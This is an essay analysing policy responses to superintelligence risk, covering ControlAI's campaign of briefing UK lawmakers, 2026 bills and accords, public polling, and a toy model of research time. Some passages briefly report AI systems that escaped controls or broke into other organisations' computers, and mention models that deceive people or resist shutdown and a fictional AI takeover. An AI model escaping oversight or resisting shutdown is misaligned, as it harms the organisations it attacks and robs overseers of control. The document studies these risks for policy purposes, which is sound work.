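Scientists have paused risky research before. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, for fear of creating dangerous microbes. Researchers generally complied. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on safety measures that let most of the work resume, and the US government issued formal guidelines the following year.

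The pause worked partly because researchers could use the time well. They sorted experiments by risk and planned to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, neither of which required doing the forbidden experiments first. The field was also small and mostly publicly funded, and no industry yet had hundreds of billions of dollars at stake. AI companies, however, have investors to satisfy, and the properties they most need to study may appear only in the models that a pause would forbid.

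Human cloning is an example of longer restraint. Many countries banned the cloning of people after scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and there is no credible evidence that anyone has done it. But few people wanted cloned children, and the method often produced failed pregnancies and unhealthy animals. Cloning a person also would not give a country the wealth and military power it might gain by secretly building a superintelligence.

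## Explaining the risk to legislators and governments

Only a government can impose a moratorium or force AI companies to admit inspectors, so campaigners have to persuade people in power that the danger is real. They contact a legislator, offer a private briefing, and then ask for a public commitment. After that, they try to get the legislator to take action in parliament, such as proposing an amendment, and eventually to get a law passed. Most efforts stop after the public commitment. A legislator can sign a statement alone, but changing the law takes a majority and usually the government's support.

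ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, has been trying to explain the risk to legislators in Britain since late 2024. Andrea (2026), writing for the organisation, hopes that a coalition of countries will ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate an international agreement like those that limit nuclear weapons.

### How ControlAI recruited supporters

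ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament. About three policy advisers approached lawmakers, briefed those who agreed to meet and asked each to sign a statement. The signatories cite experts' warnings about extinction, say that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, according to an Effective Altruism Forum post co-written by lgonza.

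In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recounts that MPs and their staff first advised her that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". The first ten supporters were the hardest to win, but after 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing their colleagues to the campaign. Many lawmakers were surprised to learn that no engineer had programmed AI systems to deceive people or resist being shut down. After one lawmaker interrupted her to ask what they could do about the problem, she began raising practical steps earlier in each meeting.

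ControlAI held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the politicians it met who did not already support the campaign signed afterwards. At that rate, 160 meetings with one new politician each would produce about 78 signatures, so many of the 125 probably signed before a meeting or without one. Lawmakers who agree to a briefing are also probably more open to the message than those who ignore the invitation. Even so, meetings worked far better than emails. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which led directly to an estimated five to ten signatures.

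lgonza's post compares the campaign with eight others, including these three.

| Campaign | Supporters | Time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | An amendment and a bill, neither with government support |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature law | 246 parliamentarians | 5½ years | A bill that stalled in 2025 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months | A referendum in 2016, after much wider political pressure |
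| Friends of the Earth, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3½ years | The Climate Change Act 2008 |

ControlAI gathered signatures about twice as fast as Zero Hour, on a subject that few politicians were familiar with. But members of a group that works with ControlAI, and that some ControlAI staff founded, wrote the comparison. Much of their data came from ControlAI, which also commented on their draft. They disclose all this and conclude that donors should give ControlAI more money. The campaigns also asked for different things. The Friends of the Earth figure, for example, counts MPs who signed a parliamentary motion, which commits them to little.

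### From signatures to legislation

About half of the 93 Westminster signatories sit in the House of Commons, where they make up roughly 7% of the 650 members. The signatories had called for regulation, a much weaker demand than a ban. Ministers, who would decide whether ControlAI's proposals advanced, were hearing mostly from companies. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, they recorded at least 530 AI-related meetings with the industry and about one with ControlAI. These figures are not directly comparable, because ControlAI concentrated on legislators outside the government and the records do not show what the companies asked for.

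The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence after the briefings. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a supporter of the campaign, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill with ControlAI's help, and 11 MPs sponsored it. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reproduces the text, which the Commons debated on 16 June. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems if an AI system had compromised important networks and posed a catastrophic risk. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills, and the minister would have to explain any shutdown order to Parliament within seven days.

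In July, Sobel urged the Lords to take up the proposal. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, did so, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected the idea in September, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed by Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). That is a good objection to relying on a national switch, but it doesn't apply to an emergency caused by a system running in a British data centre.

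Sobel introduced a separate bill on 8 September to ban superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI drafted it (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). The ban would cover any AI system able to seriously damage national security by displacing or evading the human authorities responsible for it. The bill would also create criminal offences, restrict the steps that lead to such systems and oblige the government to seek a global ban. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. The government refused but was "exploring" narrower measures, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

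The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was set for 13 November. A bill of this kind rarely becomes law without government support, partly because a single MP can block it if there is no time for a debate. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often use such bills to draw attention to an issue. Sobel's bill has done that, but it has very little chance of becoming law.

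### What expert statements add

Most legislators cannot judge a technical argument about how neural networks acquire goals, so they look at who believes it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence declaration that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement proposed no remedy, so people who disagreed about regulation could all sign it, and a minister could accept it without having to do anything.

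The Statement made the subject respectable, and ControlAI's statement begins by citing its message. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The experts called extinction a risk in 2023, but ControlAI's statement goes further by asking lawmakers to declare that superintelligence would compromise security. A legislator who later learns how much experts disagree might feel misled.

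A briefing, unlike a statement, lets a legislator ask questions. Over about nine months, ControlAI briefed 18 members of the US Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices. Some politicians know very little about AI beforehand. Another advocate, quoted by García Martínez, met a member of Congress in 2025 who did not know that people cannot simply read how a language model works.

On 23 September 2026, Altman and Amodei took their warnings to the UN Security Council. Amodei said that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. The Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them. A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme to control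 AI".

### What governments did in 2026

The United States preferred voluntary measures. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* recounts that in June, Trump signed an order that lets developers choose whether to share new models with the government before release. On 29 September, he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, but no court can enforce it. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

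After Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the US government announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Axios reported that another exchange was due by November. The talks could help the two governments develop the inspections that a treaty would need, but neither has agreed to limit its most capable models.

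Congress had done little to restrain the AI industry when Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill little chance of passing, because Republicans controlled Congress and its members had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

The British government's language changed more. In November 2025, a minister wrote only that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A year later, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was at a "tipping point". He plans to make AI the main subject of Britain's year leading the G20, a group of large economies, and to seek an agreement at its summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the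 sand* gives his four aims as human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. He has also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. These measures fall short of the ban ControlAI wants.

### Whether explanation or incidents changed minds

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that a policy tends to advance when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political moment coincide. Campaigners can supply the proposal and describe the problem. In 2026, AI systems that broke into other organisations' computers made the problem much harder to ignore.

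Politicians often cited the incidents as their reason for acting. Sanders's office justified his bill by citing systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that had escaped controls or entered other companies' systems, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Ten members of the House of Representatives mentioned escaped agents when they asked its leaders to speed up AI bills. In the Lords, the Hugging Face attack was one reason for amendments to strengthen the AI Security Institute's legal powers, Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports.

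But ControlAI had won its 125 signatures, Sobel had proposed the shutdown power, and Trump had issued his order on sharing models before OpenAI disclosed the attack in July, so the incidents cannot have caused any of these. They probably helped Sobel find an audience for his existing proposal, and perhaps allies for a more ambitious one.

Burnham instead cited a letter from the AI Security Institute, whose staff wrote that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months" and that there was no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems. He also said there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office under his predecessor,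 but Burnham's remarks don't show how much that mattered.

Comparing countries doesn't settle the question either. British and American politicians learned of the same incidents, and Britain's leader, Burnham, responded with more alarm than Trump did. Britain had the more intensive campaign, but its government institute also had about eight times the annual budget of its American counterpart, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Trump, unlike Burnham, had made winning the AI race against China a national priority.

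### Warnings that encourage a race

People who hear that a technology could be immensely powerful may decide to build it. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor in the company, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised in 2010. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That May he wrote to Elon Musk that nobody could stop people from developing it, so it would be better if someone other than Google did so first. They co-founded OpenAI that year. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

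Altman's account is good evidence that warnings influenced who built the companies and when. It is weaker evidence that no such companies would exist without the warnings, because neural networks were improving quickly by 2012 and Google was already investing heavily in them. The warnings also reached entrepreneurs who could start a company, whereas backbench legislators cannot train a frontier model.

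Governments can build AGI themselves or pay others to. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a race to AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The commission was mainly concerned about rivalry with China, so warnings about extinction may have had little influence on its recommendation. A closer example is Baroness Berger, a leading supporter of ControlAI's campaign, who was interviewed by Ahmed (2026) in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* She asked for formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat and for serious investment in British AI. The two aims are compatible if the money goes to narrower systems, but a government could easily act on only the second request.

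Tan's model of two rival countries suggests that warnings are most likely to backfire when they convince ministers that AGI is a bigger prize. In the basic example, a country that expects its rival to deploy AGI anyway gains 70 by going first, however bad a catastrophe would be, so warning ministers of a worse one doesn't change the gain. If they come to believe that the prize is worth 200 instead of 100, the gain rises to 150. Persuading them that nobody could control the system lowers their estimate of the chance that it would be aligned, and the gain of 70 disappears if that estimate falls from 80% to 10%.

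Sobel makes the argument about control in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, writing that a superintelligence would endanger the country that built it and could not serve as its weapon. This message is the least likely to start a race to build one, but it works only if ministers believe it, and companies that expect to solve alignment will tell them otherwise.

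### Warnings that serve the companies

When the people selling a product call it dangerous, listeners reasonably ask what they stand to gain. A warning advertises the product's power, and strict rules could burden small competitors more than large ones. In May 2023 Altman asked a US Senate committee for an agency that would license the most capable models. That October, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. LeCun also had an interest, because he worked at the time for Meta, which gave its models away and would have lost from such rules.

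The companies' later conduct doesn't fit a simple plan to get themselves regulated. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models guard against catastrophic harm. García Martínez reports that technology companies and investors were preparing to spend up to $200 million on the 2026 US elections to unseat politicians who didn't support AI development enough. This spending suggests much of the industry expects regulation to cost it money. But it doesn't clear the companies that issue warnings, since a company can call for regulation in general while opposing any particular rule that would restrict it.

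People without a company to protect have given similar warnings. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and the staff of the AI Security Institute work for the British government. A legislator can therefore discount everything the companies say about the danger and still have reason to investigate it. The companies' motives matter more in judging the remedies they propose. They have more reason to support an accord that no court can enforce than a law that lets independent inspectors stop a training run, which could cost them a great deal of money.

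## Explaining the risk to the public

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want stricter rules for AI, but they rank AI well below other public problems. Hearing the argument about extinction makes people somewhat more worried, at least immediately afterwards. There is little evidence that the worry lasts or leads them to act.

### What Americans tell pollsters

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The institute, a think tank that favours regulation, asked them to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. The ban would have lasted until research proved such systems safe, so it was close to a moratorium. Most of these voters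 would apparently accept a moratorium if the alternative were no regulation, but they would rather have standards.

The policy descriptions probably affected the result. The standards were supposed to prevent AI from being used to make bioweapons or from evading human control, while the no-regulation option made users responsible for any illegal activity. The institute also asked whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they could show they could control it, and 82% agreed, although only 21% had preferred a similar policy, a temporary ban, to standards. People readily agree with a sensible-sounding statement when they aren't offered an alternative. Support for banning local data centres also fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with safeguards instead of one with no AI rules. The AI Policy Institute acknowledges that the size of the majority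 for oversight depends on the question.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), shows that 64% opposed building superhuman AI, either permanently or until someone could show that it was safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. Respondents had first read a short description of superhuman AI, so some were giving an opinion on something they had just heard of.

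Both sponsors want tighter rules, but university polls have also found majorities for regulation. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of 1,397 adults polled by telephone in March said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* topline report (2026), 68% of 1,320 adults questioned in June and July thought it had done too little. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 59% of 5,154 adults wanted strict regulation that summer and 25% wanted minimal regulation.

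These majorities may have little to do with extinction. Annenberg asked about AI's likely effects in 13 areas, from utility bills to medical research, and human survival was not one of them. People were most pessimistic about privacy, where 69% expected a negative effect.

Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. Quinnipiac found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) asked about society in general, and only 39% said more harm and 9% more good, because 52% chose equal amounts of each, an answer Quinnipiac had not offered. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* notes that many people choose such a middle option when given one.

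Questions about extinction itself also get very different answers. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 voters agreed with the Statement on AI Risk, which says that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. YouGov has instead asked how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth", a question quoted in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024). In March 2025, 37% said they were concerned. The two results are compatible, because people can favour precautions against a danger that doesn't worry them much. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues similarly found that 400 registered voters rated existential risks as less likely than economic or ethical ones but more damaging.

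### How much people care

A legislator needs to know how many voters hold an opinion and how many would change their vote because of it. Suppose 70,000 people in a district favour a moratorium and 1% of them would switch their vote to a candidate who supported it. Another 10,000 oppose it, perhaps because they work in the industry, and 10% of them would switch away from that candidate. Supporting the moratorium would gain the candidate 700 votes and lose 1,000, although supporters outnumber opponents seven to one.

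The numbers are invented, but AI does seem to be a low priority for most people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States. Respondents considered the use of AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, but that doesn't show how they will vote.

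Public opinion has moved fastest on data centres, which people can see for themselves. Annenberg found that opposition to new ones nearby rose from 49% to 61% between early spring and summer 2026. The share who thought there was too little regulation rose only from 65% to 68% over the same period, which could be chance. Local opposition gives politicians a reason to pay attention to AI, though perhaps not to its most serious risks. When Quinnipiac asked opponents of data centres for their reasons, 72% cited electricity costs. Most of this polling took place before the public learned of the Hugging Face attack, so people may now care more about losing control of AI.

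### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" at Harvard

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, is the best-known attempt to explain the danger to the public. It argues that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the right goals, and that developers would have to succeed on the first critical try. The book uses parables instead of technical detail, tells a story in which an AI called Sable escapes and eventually wipes out humanity, and ends by calling for a worldwide halt.

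Soares presented the book at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who put counterarguments to him, and then took questions. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the mean estimate among the 89 people who completed both surveys rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine of them raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

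| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers may have moved most because the arguments were new to them, or because their earlier answers were guesses. They also became much more confident in their estimates, though an hour with one advocate may not justify that confidence. The experts' fall comes from only two people.

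The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change. Attendees chose from seven ranges, so moving from "40–60%" to "60–80%" counted as a rise of 20 points.

The survey is weak evidence about the wider public, because the audience chose to come and was already unusually worried. It had no control group to show how answers would have changed after an hour on another subject. Some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, though the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if they left because they were unconvinced, the result is too high. Soares co-wrote the paper, so he helped judge the effect of his own talk.

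### Randomised experiments

Experiments that randomly assign people to messages can separate a message's effect from the views of those who choose to hear it. The largest are the three in Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They took place between February and June 2024 and included 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

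In the first experiment, the catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In the third experiment, the rise was 0.25 points, equivalent to one reader in four moving up one step. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. Even after reading the catastrophic headlines, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

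Longer texts may have more effect than headlines. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* describes an experiment in which 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risk, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Their views, surveyed before and after reading, changed substantially. Other participants read neutral explanations of AI, and describing AI systems as if they were people made little or no difference. A text's claims about danger therefore seem to affect readers more than whether it describes a model as "thinking".

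Both teams measured opinions soon after people had read the text, and neither reported a follow-up weeks later. The effects of persuasion can fade quickly. When political scientists led by Alan Gerber randomly varied television advertising in the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas, the advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences, but most of the effect disappeared within about a week. A campaign about extinction may need to repeat its message for years, and nobody has tested whether that works.

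### Jobs and children instead of extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigners should talk to the public about topics other than existential risk. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of the six themes.

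Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They admit that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, seems to be a counterexample. They answer that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War, whereas nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

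The test measured which messages people preferred, not whether the messages changed anyone's mind or led anyone to write to a legislator. The least popular of the six themes could still be persuasive. Several members of the team also work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigns. Another problem is that people in the team's focus groups who worried about their jobs rarely saw this as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

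Worry about jobs may also lead to laws that don't help prevent extinction. A government could pay to retrain workers and keep chatbots away from children without limiting the training of more powerful models. Trippenbach and colleagues expect greater public interest in AI to create demand for wider controls as well. A little evidence supports this, since Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. But these searches don't show that people support a moratorium.

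### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics think the public should hear less about extinction because the subject distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called for serious discussion of "actual risks" instead of "fearmongering narratives".

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this. If fear of extinction crowds out other worries, people who read the catastrophic headlines should have become less concerned about present harms. In the first experiment, these readers rated AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms. In the second, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction. In the third, larger experiment, there was no such fall. Hoes and Gilardi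 conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

Their experiments provide little evidence about legislators, who have time to debate only a limited number of bills. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) consider this version of the objection in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* and find it largely unsupported too. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist, because a measure that reduces bias may do nothing to prevent a takeover. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute.

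Swoboda and colleagues also say there is no evidence that talk of existential risk increased investment in AI, and that ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the worry. They overlook Altman's statement that Yudkowsky was critical to the decision to start OpenAI, which made ChatGPT. Tests have counted against the claim that warnings distract the public, but it is harder to dismiss the idea that warnings helped the industry grow.

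### Fatalism and failed forecasts

People who believe that everyone will die may decide that nothing is worth doing. The Harvard audience showed no sign of this. As their estimates of the risk rose, the share who strongly agreed that reducing it should be a global priority increased from 73% to 85%. But people who attend a public lecture on a problem are probably not the ones most likely to give up on it.

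In a 2000 review of research on health campaigns, Kim Witte and Mike Allen found that frightening messages changed behaviour most when people also believed they could do something effective about the danger. Otherwise, fear tended to make them defensive. A campaigner therefore needs to offer a believable remedy along with the warning, as ControlAI found when briefing lawmakers. A call for a treaty between the United States and China gives an ordinary citizen less to do than a call to write to a legislator about a particular bill.

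Warnings can also lose credibility if the predicted disaster doesn't happen. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) criticises *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others, for asserting that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. This overstates both works' claims, because the book's prediction depends on somebody building a superintelligence and gives no date for that, and humanity survives in one of the two endings of *AI 2027*. But readers may remember only the book's title and the year 2027, without these qualifications.

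The more confidently a forecaster predicts a catastrophe, the more credibility the forecaster should lose if it doesn't happen. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster and a sceptic are equally likely to be right, and the sceptic gives a 1% chance of catastrophe within ten years. If the forecaster says 90% and ten years pass without a catastrophe, the listener should then give the forecaster only a 9% chance of having been right. If the forecaster had said 10%, that chance would be 48%, slightly below the original 50%.

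A successful warning can look like a false alarm. Before 2000, companies and governments spent heavily to correct software that stored years as two digits. Few serious failures followed, and many people concluded that the problem had never been real. If governments agreed to a moratorium and no catastrophe happened, the moratorium's opponents could say that the danger had never been real.

### Party politics

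Americans who want AI regulated can be found in both parties, but the gap between the parties depends on what pollsters ask.

| Poll and answer, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute: prefer standards to no regulation | 82% | 77% |
| Rutgers: AI should be strictly regulated | 62% | 57% |
| Annenberg: government has done too little | 80% | 58% |
| Quinnipiac: very concerned about AI | 49% | 28% |

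Annenberg asked people to judge a government led by a Republican president, which gave Democrats another reason to say it had done too little. The gap in concern is harder to explain this way.

Rutgers also found that Republicans had become more confident than Democrats that AI would act in the public interest. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident of this. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were. Trump had returned to office in the meantime and made winning the AI race a priority, so many people may have been following their party's leaders. If so, Democrats and Republicans could also divide in their support for regulation, as they have over climate change, on which they were much closer in the 1990s.

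Campaigners can try to prevent this by finding sponsors in both parties and choosing their subjects carefully. More Republicans than Democrats favoured controlling exports of AI to adversaries (72% to 61%) and testing the most capable models for threats to national security. A message about security might therefore reach people who would ignore a bill from Bernie Sanders, but it could also strengthen the case for racing China.

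### How certain a warning should sound

Campaigners disagree about whether to tell the public that catastrophe is very likely or only that nobody can rule it out. Yudkowsky and Soares tell the public it is very likely. Soares argued in a 2025 essay that people who mention the danger with embarrassment teach their listeners to find it embarrassing, and that officials respond better to someone who states the concern plainly. A mild warning can also mislead a minister about how drastic a response an adviser thinks is needed, for example if the adviser privately expects everyone to die but speaks publicly of "risks that deserve attention".

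Chappell takes the cautious approach, with a minimal argument that doesn't depend on a high probability of catastrophe. More people can honestly make this argument, since many researchers who worry about extinction put the chance nearer 10% than 90%, and a decade without disaster would not discredit it. But it may not persuade anyone to accept a moratorium, because people live with many small risks. Trippenbach and colleagues object to bluntness for a different reason. They say a title like "Everyone Dies" catches people's attention and then makes them defensive.

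The experiments don't settle this dispute because none compared a high probability with a low one in otherwise identical messages. Researchers could make that comparison cheaply by telling one group that an expert puts the risk at 90%, telling another that an expert puts it at 10%, and giving a third no probability. They would need to question everyone again a month later and count how many in each group had contacted a legislator. Even if the higher number worked better, only people who believed it could honestly use it.

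## How the three responses compare and depend on one another

Of the three responses, only alignment research could make superhuman systems safe to build. A moratorium can give researchers more time, and public explanation can win support for both, but neither improves a system's goals.

| | Alignment research | Moratorium | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise it attacks | That systems may have unintended goals, and that they would resist correction | That people will build superhuman systems | None directly |
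| Who must cooperate | Every developer close to building a superintelligence | Countries with many advanced chips, above all the United States and China | Legislators, ministers and voters |
| How soon it acts | Within days or months on known faults; unknown for superhuman systems | At once when enforced, but negotiations could take years | Months for a signature, years for a law |
| How failure would show | Possibly only when a system tries to take control | A secret project comes to light, or a rival suddenly moves ahead | Bills fail and interest fades |
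| Harm it could do | More useful models and false confidence | An advantage for careless developers, concentrated power and delayed medicines | A race to build the technology, or laws that miss the danger |

Failures of public explanation are the easiest to notice and correct, because campaigners can count votes and try again. Failures of alignment research are the hardest, because a misaligned system may pass every test, so even people who are optimistic about the research have reason not to rely on it alone. A moratorium would also delay misuse and gradual displacement.

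Each response needs the others. A moratorium needs political support and technical research into ways of checking that developers comply. The tools for deliberately slowing AI do not yet exist, according to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter from employees of AI companies. People who explain the threat to the public need a remedy to recommend, and their most persuasive evidence comes from researchers who catch models misbehaving. Alignment researchers could make progress without a moratorium or a public campaign, but they might not have enough time, and careless developers might ignore their results.

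### An illustrative model of time and effort

Let the chance that researchers learn to align superhuman systems in time be

1 − exp(−*e* × *t*),

where *e* is research effort, *t* is the number of years available, and exp(*x*) is about 2.718 raised to the power *x*. This is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from data. An effort of 0.1 gives researchers roughly a 10% chance of success in each year that they are still looking. Over five years, the chance is 39%. Doubling either the effort or the time raises it to 63%, because only their product matters.

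Suppose public explanation raises the chance of a five-year pause from 10% to 30%. A pause adds 24 points when it happens, so making it 20 percentage points more likely adds about 5 points on average. Public explanation could have the same effect by persuading donors and governments to increase research effort by 16%.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of success without a pause | Chance with a five-year pause | Points added by explanation |
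|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 39% | 63% | 4.8 |
| Without stronger models, researchers can do only two years' useful work during the pause | 39% | 50% | 2.2 |
| There is a 50% chance that no amount of effort would solve the problem | 20% | 32% | 2.4 |
| Research effort is a fifth as great | 10% | 18% | 1.7 |
| Research effort is five times as great | 92% | 99% | 1.5 |
| The campaign also creates a 10% chance that only careful developers stop | 39% | 63% | 1.8 |

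A five-year pause helps most when researchers would otherwise have an even chance of success. It adds little if they have almost solved the problem or are nowhere near solving it, though a much longer halt could still help in the second case. With a fifth of the basic effort, researchers would need 50 years to reach a 63% chance of success.

A pause with a fixed end has a further weakness if the problem might be insoluble. In the third row, extra time and effort cannot raise the chance above 50%. A halt that lasted until someone could show that superintelligence was safe would also protect people in the other half of cases, but it might have to be permanent.

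In the last row, careful developers stop, and a developer that does a fifth as much alignment work builds the system after five years. The chance of success then falls from 39% to 10%. If the campaign made this failed pause more than 16% likely, it would do more harm than good.

### Four ways to survive

Most analyses describe how AI might destroy humanity. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask instead how people might survive, and find four main ways:

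- Scientific obstacles stop anyone from building extremely powerful systems (a "technical plateau").
- Humanity bans the research (a "cultural plateau").
- Extremely powerful systems exist, but destroying humanity would not serve their goals ("alignment").
- Some systems do have that aim, but people reliably detect and disable them ("oversight").

None of the three responses relies on AI progress stalling for technical reasons, and such a plateau would make them largely unnecessary. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it will happen, because AI could help improve AI. They add that even human-level systems could be dangerous if people put millions of them in charge of the economy and weapons.

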